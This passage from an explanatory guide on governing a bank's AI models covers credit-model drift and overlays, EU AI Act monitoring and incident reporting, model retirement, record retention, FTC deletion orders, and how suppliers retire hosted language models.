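A data scientist first checks whether the bank's payment system failed to collect some instalments or a data feed changed. She finds neither problem, but almost all the extra late payers rent their homes. Renters' early arrears suggest that about 11% of them will default, where the model predicted 8%.

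The bank now needs a temporary correction, which the Federal Reserve's guidance calls an *overlay*. The bank could multiply renters' scores by about 1.4, which would mean refusing renters whose old score was roughly 7.3% or more. Some of those renters would have repaid. Renters may also differ from owners in age or race, so the bank has to check the effect on protected groups first. It could instead send those applications to loan officers, which would be slower but would let them judge each case individually. Either change creates a new version, which needs approval and an expiry date.

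Retraining takes longer because July's loans will not have a full year of outcomes until July 2027. The data scientists could train the model to predict early arrears instead, but that is a different outcome. They also risk fitting the model to a short bad spell. A model can respond too strongly as well as too slowly. Upstart's chief executive said its model had overreacted to economic signals.

If the scores become unusable, the owner has to suspend the model. Withdrawing it permanently is a separate decision. Going back to the previous version will not help if both versions use the same broken feed or if conditions have changed since both were built. The other fallback is to have loan officers decide applications, but the bank receives about 200 each working day. If an officer can decide 15 a day, the bank would need at least 14 officers, so it should find out in advance whether it could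 spare that many.

### Monitoring and incident duties in the EU

In some cases an organisation must also tell an authority. The EU AI Act gives separate monitoring duties to the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, and a lender that builds its own credit model has both. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Financial institutions may build these elements into monitoring systems they already have under EU financial law, if the protection is equivalent.

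The Act originally required the European Commission to impose a template for the plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the main high-risk rules apply to providers of credit models.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority. Banks can meet the monitoring duty through EU financial law, but they should not assume that this also covers the duties to suspend and report. Deployers in general must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a lender that kept them only that long would delete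 them before it knew which borrowers had defaulted.

A *serious incident* is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). For a credit model, the most likely of these is a breach of fundamental rights duties through unlawful discrimination. The Commission's draft guidance counts a significant drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The drop would still have to lead to one of the listed harms to be a serious incident. As of the summer of 2026, the Commission had not published a final version of the guidance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's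 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the time runs from awareness, a lender that monitors poorly may report much later than one that monitors carefully. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A lender that rushes to retrain a discriminatory model could break this rule, so before retraining it should stop using the model, preserve the faulty version and report the incident.

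The start date of these provider duties is less clear. The 2026 amendments postponed the chapter sections that classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them, but did not name the articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reads those articles as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The rules that make credit models high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect on those models before then, though a cautious lender would have the procedure ready earlier.

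### Language models without a single right answer

The bank's letter-drafting system needs a different kind of monitoring because it could explain the same refusal in many acceptable ways. Some parts of a letter are still either right or wrong. Zhou treats an output as a factual error if it contradicts an authoritative source or omits something an expert would consider necessary. The decision log is the authoritative source for a refusal letter, and software can compare the reasons in every letter with the logged ones before the bank sends it.

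A person has to check the letters for tone, clarity and misleading emphasis, but can read only a sample. The bank sends about 830 refusal letters a month. If 1% of them misled the applicant and an employee read 100, she would find no misleading letters about a third of the time. A sample without errors is therefore weak evidence that serious errors are rare. A second language model could read every letter, but it may miss the same errors as the first, so employees should regularly check its assessments against their own.

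The system's behaviour can also change without a new release by the bank, for example when the supplier updates the model or somebody edits a document the system looks up. Zhou recommends rerunning fixed sets of test questions after such changes, with separate sets for factual accuracy, privacy leaks, bias, out-of-scope advice and attempts to manipulate the system. These recommendations come from a proposed framework and one case study, which don't show how many faults such tests catch.

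The bank could run 50 invented refusals through the system every night, several times each, because the system may write a good letter on one run and a bad one on the next. It should add new cases as real applicants raise new problems, so that the tests stay close to the cases the system handles.

While employees still approve the letters, their corrections are another useful signal. If they rewrite 12% of drafts in September and 25% in October, the system has probably got worse. A fall to 3% is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the employees may have stopped reading them closely. The bank can find out by adding a few deliberately faulty drafts to the queue and counting how many the employees catch.

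## Retiring a model

Retirement is permanent, whereas a bank that suspends its credit model while engineers repair a data feed expects to use the model again. When version 3.3 replaces version 3.2, the bank retires only version 3.2 and keeps the model's register entry open. When it retires the model, it stops using every version to decide applications. A bank that built its own model can choose the retirement date, but a customer of a hosted model often cannot.

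### Grounds for withdrawal

Poor performance is the most obvious reason to withdraw a model. Monitoring may reveal errors that retraining does not correct, or the bank may have patched the scores so often that nobody can explain them. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked banks to consider whether changed conditions called for adjusting, redeveloping or replacing a model. The 2026 text mentions overlays, adjustment and redevelopment, and leaves the choice to each bank's policy. That policy should set a point at which the bank stops repairing a model, such as the need for a third overlay within two years.

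Other grounds for retiring a model have little to do with its accuracy. A better model may be available, even if the current one is sound. The bank may have stopped offering the loans the model scores, while the model still runs every night on customers' data. Or the bank may learn that a supplier collected some of the training data unlawfully.

A model may also have no owner. If the head of consumer lending leaves and nobody takes over the credit model, nobody with authority will answer its alarms. The keeper of the register could allow 30 days to find a new owner and, if none is found, begin a planned withdrawal. Switching the model off at once would be risky, because there is a good chance that nobody knows who uses an unowned model.

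Staff rarely get credit for removing features or models. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform where they worked on recommendation models. Engineers there can justify a new feature by showing a gain on one measure, but to remove one they must show that no measure gets worse, so weak features tend to stay. Whole models probably accumulate for the same reason. A bank could therefore search its register once a year for models that nobody has used recently.

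### Tracing what depends on the score

Suppose the bank decides in January 2027 to replace its credit model at the end of June. The register entry lists two systems that use the old score, the loan decision software and the letter-drafting system. The bank finds a third in its database logs, a *collections model* that ranks late borrowers for phone calls. Its builders used the credit score as an input and never told the credit model's owner.

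*Retirement Phase*, a checklist for ordinary software from the US electricity research institute EPRI, includes this kind of search. Staff check who has access, whether any other business process uses the software, what contracts require, and whether some users still need an older version.

If the bank simply switched off the credit model, the collections model would receive a blank for every new borrower. If its code turned blanks into zeros, all new borrowers would look safe and the bank would phone them last.

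Sending the new model's score instead would cause a less visible fault. For example, if the old model gave a borrower 8%, the new one gives her 5%, and the collections model puts people at 7% or more at the top of the list, she would no longer get an early call, although her finances had not changed. The data scientists can fix this by running past applications through the new credit model and retraining the collections model on the results. They already know how those borrowers repaid, so they don't have to wait a year. But they should use applications from outside the new credit model's training data, because its scores on that data will look more accurate than its scores in live use.

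Tests on stored data can miss a dependence even when engineers are looking for one, as happened at Pinterest. Its search model took 111 features. Arun and colleagues scrambled or blanked features in the test data to see how much the model relied on them, and picked out nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 that seemed to matter little. When they retrained the model without each set, accuracy changed by at most 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they tried the three models on live searches, the one without the 59 features did worse on a secondary measure, so Pinterest removed only the 48, or 43% of the total.

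One reason such tests mislead is that features overlap. If two features carry the same information, a model may work well without one of them but not without both. On a second Pinterest model, which ranks images, the engineers tested 189 groups of features that had each seemed harmless when scrambled alone. The separate results added up to a 6.6% improvement in one accuracy measure, but scrambling all the groups together improved it by only 3.1%. A measure of how well the model predicted clickthroughs got about 3.8% worse.

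This evidence comes from two models at one company and concerns removing inputs rather than whole models. The single bad result in the live search test could also be due to chance. Even so, it is a good reason for the bank to follow its tests on old data with a live trial. Arun and colleagues add that a removal with no average effect can still harm a subgroup. They compared only US and non-US users, although the search model serves people in more than 45 languages.

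### From notice to switch-off

In February the owner announces the deprecation to every team that uses the score. The notice gives the switch-off date, the replacement, a person to contact, and what each team must change beforehand. Complaints staff need the notice too, because they will have to explain old decisions after the model is switched off.

The bank then runs the old and new models in parallel, much as it would for a new version, but it also has to run the connected systems on both scores. For example, the two collections models could each produce a daily phone list for eight weeks, and staff could look into the borrowers who appear near the top of only one list.

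Once every known user has moved to the new score, the bank can withhold the old one for one quiet morning to see what breaks. Staff should watch the outputs of connected systems as well as the error alerts, because a missing score may not trigger an alert. Pinterest also removes features in stages. It first stops engineers from adding a withdrawn feature back into a model, then hides the data from readers, then stops writing it to datasets, and then stops logging it. The bank could likewise stop sending the old score in June but keep the model ready to restart until the end of July.

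After that, the IT department deletes the model's scheduled jobs and passwords, removes working copies from data scientists' machines, and cancels any data feed that only this model used. If the model stays available, an employee who prefers the old score may keep using it with nobody monitoring it. The archive should be separate from the live systems, and the bank should test that it can reproduce old decisions before it dismantles anything.

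When a bank withdraws a model because of serious harm or unlawful data, it has to reverse the usual order by switching the model off and relying on loan officers before it traces the other users.

The last step is to close the model's register entry. US guidance on this has changed. The 2011 letter called for organisations to keep an inventory of models in use, under development "or recently retired". The current Federal Reserve text describes information about models "under development or in use". A bank could therefore remove a model from its register the day it switches the model off and still follow the guidance.

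Deleting a retired model's entry from the register would be a mistake, because a complaints officer would look there for the model behind an old refusal. The entry should stay, with the retirement date, the reason, the replacement, the location of the archive and the name of somebody who can run it. ValidMind, which sells register software, explains in *Archive and delete models* that users must archive an entry before they can delete it, and that deletion is permanent. A bank could allow deletion only of entries created by mistake.

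### What to keep, and for how long

The woman the bank refused in June 2026 may complain long after the model is retired. To answer her, the bank needs her entry in the decision log, her letter, and a working copy of version 3.2. The law requires the bank to keep only some of these.

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act sets how long providers must keep their documents. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the minimum period for keeping their logs, which is the same for deployers. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* is part of Regulation B, the main rules against credit discrimination. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers many kinds of consequential decisions.

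| Law | Records | Who keeps them | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical and quality management documents, declaration of conformity | Provider of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs | Provider and deployer | 6 months |
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice, reasons, any written complaint of a violation | Lender | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
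| Regulation B, business credit | The same | Lender | 12 months; for firms with revenue above $1 million, 60 days, or 12 months if they ask within that time |
| Regulation B | Methods, results and follow-up of a lender's self-test | Lender | 25 months after the test is complete |
| Colorado | Records that show compliance, which may include version identifiers and changelogs | Deployer | 3 years after the decision |
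| Colorado | Records that show compliance, including version identifiers, changelogs and update notices | Developer | 3 years after creating the record |

The AI Act's duties for credit models begin in December 2027. Financial institutions keep the technical documents as part of their files under EU financial law. Colorado's act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

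These periods start at different times. The AI Act's ten years run from launch, so a lender that launches a model in January 2028 and retires it in January 2036 has to keep its documents for only two more years. Regulation B's 25 months run separately for each applicant. If an applicant receives a refusal on the old model's last day, 30 June 2027, the period ends on 30 July 2029. If the lender knows that it is under investigation for a violation, or receives notice of a lawsuit, it must keep the records until the matter ends. The lender therefore has to check for open cases before each round of deletion.

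A lender that kept only the records the law requires could struggle to defend itself. US law gives applicants five years to sue over credit discrimination, almost three years longer than Regulation B requires lenders to keep records. Regulation B also lets a lender that decides by computer keep only the information it entered into the system, and does not expressly require it to keep the model. The lender could then have the applicant's information but no way to show how the model calculated her score.

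Under the rule's commentary, a lender need not keep a copy of each refusal letter if its computer system can regenerate the contents promptly. A lender that relies on this has to export the letters before switching the system off, or it will lose them.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a lender may keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for its purpose, and people can ask the lender to erase it. The lender can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. It therefore should not delete everything on the day it retires a model, but it cannot keep every file indefinitely in case somebody complains.

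Setting a different deletion date for each type of record reduces the conflict. The code, parameters and validation report usually contain little personal data, so the lender can keep them for many years. It can delete an applicant's entry in the decision log once her time to complain or sue has passed.

Deciding whether to keep the training data is harder. It holds the files of thousands of borrowers who will never complain, but without it nobody can find out whether a faulty batch of records distorted the model. The lender could remove names and account numbers and let only a few people open the files. The data would probably still count as personal under the GDPR, because somebody could match a detailed credit history to its owner. The lender therefore needs to set a date for deleting the training data as well.

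### What remains after switch-off

A model can still have effects after it is retired. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that a withdrawn system can leave behind public distrust, responsibilities that nobody accepts, weaker staff skills, contaminated records, routines built around the system, and unrepaired harm. At the bank, a "high risk" label computed from the old score might stay in a customer's file. Loan officers might go on doubting renters because the model rated them as riskier. Applicants the model wrongly refused may have taken more expensive loans elsewhere.

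The evidence for these effects is uneven. Frimpong's first case is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned from ten years of hiring decisions, mostly in favour of men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Recruiters who saw its ratings might have absorbed the same preferences, but Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence is an inference that no verified account confirms.

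Frimpong's second case is much better documented. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry that found about 26,000 families had been wrongly accused. The government resigned in January 2021, and that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is strong evidence that harm and distrust can outlast a model, but not that contaminated records or old habits do. Officials' own harsh treatment of families also did much of the damage.

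The bank can look for such effects. It can search customer files for labels based on the old score and remove them or mark them as out of date, and it can compare its lending procedures from before and after the withdrawal. It can also give loan officers 50 past applications without scores and see whether their decisions still follow the old model's pattern, although they might have made the same decisions without seeing the model.

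Frimpong proposes a withdrawal checklist that begins with defining what should trigger a withdrawal and ends with recording the lessons learned. In between, the organisation must name an officer responsible for the remaining risks. He concedes that organisations following the checklist would write down the evidence most likely to be used against them. He therefore expects firms to adopt it only if regulators or large customers insist, and thinks honest reports need some legal protection, as they have in aviation. Nobody has yet shown that the checklist reduces harm.

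### Deletion ordered by an authority

Sometimes a regulator forces an organisation to retire a model. Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. Its authority covers nonbank lenders but not banks.

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken people's data without permission. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition technology that it had improved with improperly obtained photos. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, as saying the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A company that deleted only the photos would keep most of the value it had gained from them.

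Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, lists further orders against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast between 2022 and 2024. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition in its shops, and the FTC alleged that false matches were likely to harm customers. Mintz (2024) quotes the proposed order, which covered the images and any models or algorithms "derived in whole or in part" from them. Locke Lord (2024) describes similar terms for X-Mode Social, a data company.

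*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes deleting a model because its training data was collected unlawfully from deleting it because it was used harmfully, and argues that regulators and litigants often seek deletion where it does not fit. Deleting a lender's model makes sense if the lender had no right to the training data. But if the data was lawful and a badly chosen threshold caused the harm, deletion would not stop the lender from setting the same threshold for its next model.

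The legal basis for ordering a company to delete a model is also partly untested. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use one of its main court powers to make companies hand over money. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend, whose article Jotwell reviews, argues that deleting a model is not really a way of surrendering profits. If so, the remedy may survive that ruling, but courts have hardly dealt with the question.

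The current FTC seems less willing to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The FTC has also reviewed past orders that might burden AI innovation and reversed one against Rytr, an AI writing service, according to *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* (JD Supra).

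An FTC settlement with the dating site OkCupid that spring supports the same conclusion. In 2014, OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy by giving users' photos to the AI company Clarifai. Particle News' *Clarifai Deletes OkCupid Photos and AI Models After FTC Settlement* reports that the order barred OkCupid from future misrepresentations and imposed no fine. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted about three million photos and the facial recognition models trained on them, according to Tech and Business' *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement*.

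A nonbank lender should still be able to comply with such an order, since a future FTC could revive the practice. It would have to find every model trained on the unlawful data, which is possible only if its register links each version to its training data. Under wording like that of the Rite Aid order, a collections model trained on the credit model's scores might also count as "derived in part" from that data. Deleting the models would leave the lender unable to re-run old decisions, and Regulation B might still require it to keep some of the applicants' information. Before deleting anything, the lender would need to agree with the FTC on which records it may keep to answer the people it refused.

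## When a supplier changes or withdraws a hosted model

The bank chose when to retire its own credit model and kept a working copy. It can do neither with the language model that drafts its refusal letters, because that model runs on a supplier's machines. Suppose the model is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut GPT-4.1 down on 14 January 2027. From that day, the bank's requests to the model will fail, and the bank will need another way to write the letters.

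The bank will probably face the same problem again before long. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the model versions sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of eleven months and stopped serving it after sixteen. By the announcement, the version's share of marketplace revenue had fallen to about a fortieth of its peak. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and Zhang and colleagues think companies with validated systems probably move more slowly. A bank is therefore likely to be among the last customers using a version when the supplier withdraws it.

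### Moving names and pinned versions

Software that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with each request. With a *moving name*, such as "gpt-4o", the supplier decides which version handles the request. A *pinned version*, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", always refers to the same release. If the bank uses a moving name, its letters can change from one day to the next, and staff may be unable to tell which version produced a particular letter.

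Many developers do not pin their models. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, scanned 692 open-source projects for risky ways of calling language models and flagged unpinned calls in 381 of them (55%). In a hand-labelled sample, about 87% of the scanner's pinning warnings were correct. The unpinned calls were in only 3% of the files, so the fix is often small. A company can send every request through one piece of code that accepts only pinned versions.

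Pinning a version fixes the trained model but not the systems that run it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made its Claude Sonnet 4 model perform worse without changing the interface customers used. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. The bank should therefore keep running its nightly tests even on a pinned version.

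Pinning does not prevent retirement either. OpenAI will shut down both "gpt-5" and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" on 11 December 2026. A July copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed only the dated version, so customers could easily have misunderstood which names would stop working. In a forum post titled *Clarification needed*, a developer whose product used a pinned version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the moving name would keep working. Customers who have trained a model further on their own data lose that version on the day the original model shuts down.

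A supplier can also withdraw a moving name without having offered a pinned equivalent. Developers could once use the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" to reach the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed that name in February 2026 and has never released a pinned version of the later GPT-4o. A company that had built its prompts around that model could not keep using it.

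### How much notice suppliers give

OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, summarises the policies of Anthropic and Google.

| Supplier | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly only 2 weeks for previews | Notice may be shorter for safety or compliance reasons |
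| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Gives a date before which it will not retire an active model; has promised to preserve the weights of retired models |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Gives an earliest possible shutdown date for generally available Gemini models |

A supplier may give less notice than its published minimum. OpenAI gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, half its stated minimum for generally available models, and gave no reason in its notice. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice". A supplier may also postpone a shutdown, as Google did in early March 2026 when it moved the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June.

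The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In July, OpenAI advised GPT-5 customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had spent the summer testing the first replacement had to choose between adopting a model that was no longer recommended and repeating the tests on the new one.

Anthropic's promise concerns a model's *weights*, its trained parameters. If Anthropic keeps the weights, it could in principle run an old model again, perhaps to investigate a complaint. But the bank would not hold the weights, so it could use the old model only if Anthropic agreed to run it.

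### The withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

People who use a model through an app may get less notice than developers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after users objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style. On 29 January 2026, the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using the model in their own custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

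OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Wu analysed 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o. The posts covered what users had gained from long use of the model, whether the newer ones could replace it, and how OpenAI had handled the change. Wu found the posts through the campaign's hashtag, so they show what campaigners objected to but not how many other users agreed.

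A bank whose loan officers use such an app should ask them what they rely on before it accepts a replacement. It also should not assume that the app always runs the same model version. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

### How developers respond to a retirement

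Kim studied what developers do when a supplier retires a model they use. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for *commits* (saved changes to code) that mentioned a retired model along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026. An automated filter matched 5,139 of them to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

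Two researchers independently checked a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Many of the others just updated a list of models or some documentation. False matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it. Kim's adjustment for this raised the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to an estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

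A late commit does not prove that a service had broken. Among the genuine late migrations, the researchers classed 40% as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. Repairs made after shutdown were therefore about a third of all migrations. Some of the other developers may have stopped using the model before the shutdown and edited the code later, but the study also misses broken projects that nobody repaired.

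The sample includes only open-source projects, and a bank with a register and a validation team may well do better. But popular projects, which might be expected to have more careful maintainers, were just as late as obscure ones.

Kim also compared retirements with different notice periods. These shares are from before the adjustment for false matches.

| Notice | What the supplier retired | Migrations made after shutdown |
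|---|---|---:|
| 60 to 114 days | Six Claude models | 79% to 98% |
| About 6 to 8 months | Five OpenAI models or model families | 59% to 97% |
| One year | OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building assistants | 14% |

A year's notice seems to have worked far better than two months', but only one retirement in the comparison, that of the Assistants API, had a firm one-year notice. Developers also had to rewrite their code to leave that API, rather than just change a model's name, which may have made them plan earlier. Six months' notice did not reliably help, since 97% of migrations away from one OpenAI model with that much notice were late.

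Across 13 retirements, the link between longer notice and fewer late migrations fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Kim's analysis of individual commits found a much stronger link, but it treats hundreds of commits about the same retirement as largely separate evidence.

Most developers had written the model's name directly into their program. Some 94% of migrations changed source code, and the rest changed only settings or documentation. In 26% of migrations, developers had to change the name in three or more files, so they could easily have missed one.

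An *abstraction layer* is code between an application and its suppliers that lets staff change models in one place. Only 3% of migrations were in projects that already had one, and 70% of these were late, compared with 72% of those in projects without one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller, but the medians do not clearly support this. Developers added a median of 20 lines in projects with a layer and eight in projects without, perhaps because projects with layers were larger. Even with a layer, somebody has to notice the shutdown date and test the replacement.

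About 8% of genuine migrations involved a silent failure, in which the software showed users no error. One application that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The bank's system could similarly put the same default reason in every refusal letter. The bank should program the system to stop and alert an employee when the model returns no answer.

### Better averages and worse answers

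A replacement model can answer every request and still do parts of the job worse. A negative flip occurs when a new version gets wrong what the old one got right. Negative flips are harder to identify in a language model because its answers vary from run to run. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) dealt with this by asking three OpenAI models the same 900 public test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model.

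Xu and Wu called a question reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. For example, a question would normally count if a model answered it correctly 45 times out of 50 and its successor only 30 times. To check the method, they shuffled the labels showing which model had given each answer and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The shuffled data produced almost no reliable changes, so chance is unlikely to explain those in the real data.

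| Change of model | Test | Average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
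| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, performance on some questions got reliably worse, even when the average rose. The rates could be lower for ordinary work, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were neither nearly perfect nor hopeless.

The result in the last row also depends heavily on how a correct answer is defined. The score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking allowed small differences in format. An employee reading a letter might not care about such differences, but a program that extracts the reasons from the letter could fail because of them.

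Xu and Wu found 202 reliable declines across all the comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing each question once would have missed most of them. When Xu and Wu picked one answer at random from each model, a right answer turned wrong in only 87 of the 202 cases, and in 88 other cases where there had been no reliable decline.

The effect of changing models also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same prompts for grading how well passages answered search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. With a simple prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a prompt that broke the task into questions, the same move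 raised agreement on both sets.

When Yu and colleagues used the simple prompt, 28.0% of all judgements were ones that GPT-4o mini had got right and its successor, GPT-5 mini, got wrong. This means GPT-5 mini got wrong nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o mini had got right. Yu and colleagues report the 28.0% as a share of the judgements GPT-4o mini had got right, but it must be a share of all judgements, because the fall in agreement implies a loss of more than a third of those it had got right. With the longer prompt, the equivalent figure was 11.5% of all judgements, even though average agreement rose. Some updates changed much less, such as the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, where the figure with the simple prompt was 2.3%.

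Predicting which cases will get worse would take less work than testing them all. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models helped more often with hard mathematics and programming. When the researchers sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, only one of the three updates they highlight showed a clear net gain. A bank could not rely on this method for hosted models, because the method needs internal data that they do not expose and an old model that is still running.

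### Preparing for the next switch

For a hosted model, the bank's register entry should also give the exact model name that its software sends, whether that name refers to a pinned version, and the earliest date on which the supplier could withdraw it. The supplier's notice also has to reach someone at the bank. Suppliers email the account holder, and Kim found that this fails when a contractor opened the account. Several developers learned of a retirement only when their software stopped working. The bank can give the supplier a shared address that two named employees check. It can also run a program that checks the shutdown dates OpenAI publishes for its models and raises an alarm when a new date appears.

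The bank needs its own test set because a public test reveals little about how a model will handle its letters, and a new model may have been trained on the public questions. It could extend its 50 nightly test refusals to 200, so that they cover every reason it gives, including awkward combinations. It should run GPT-4.1 on each of them 20 times before 14 January and store the results, because after that date it will have nothing else to compare a replacement with. It should also keep the tests on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to close on 30 November 2026.

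Chishti and colleagues propose that a company write down how the model must behave, group its tests by risk, and block any update that fails in any group, even if its overall score is high. The bank might require the reasons in every test letter to match the decision log, and 95% of letters to meet its standard for clarity. A replacement that wrote clearer letters but sometimes gave a wrong reason would then fail. The proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers tried it with only 25 prompts, and they acknowledge that they set the pass marks by intuition.

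The fallback named in the register could be standard letters, which ordinary software fills in from the decision log. They may read less well, but no supplier can withdraw them. Alternatively, the bank could approve a second supplier's model in advance, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The bank should use the fallback for one day every few months to check that it still works.

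Some protection has to come from the contract. The bank could ask for:

- at least six months' notice of any retirement, or a year for a system that would take long to replace
- no change to a pinned version without warning
- a period in which the old and new versions are both available
- prompt notice of faults that affected the bank's requests

OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. A small lender may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, in which case it should plan around the shortest notice those terms allow. If a bank buys software from a vendor that uses a hosted model, the contract should require the vendor to name the model and pass on any notice it receives.

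Finally, the bank should treat a replacement as a new version that needs approval, even if the supplier describes it as a straightforward upgrade. Suppose the bank needs 77 days: two weeks to run the tests, three to rewrite the prompts, two for the validator's review, and four in which employees read every letter before it goes out. If it had started on 14 October, it would finish on 30 December, two weeks before GPT-4.1 shuts down. Sixty days' notice would be too short, so a bank whose supplier promises no more than that should start testing a likely successor as soon as it is released. If the replacement has not passed by the shutdown date, the bank should send standard letters until it does.

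## Fairness review by protected attribute

In a fairness review, staff compare how a model treats people who differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. The credit model in the running example may still need this review, even though it has no input for race or sex.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

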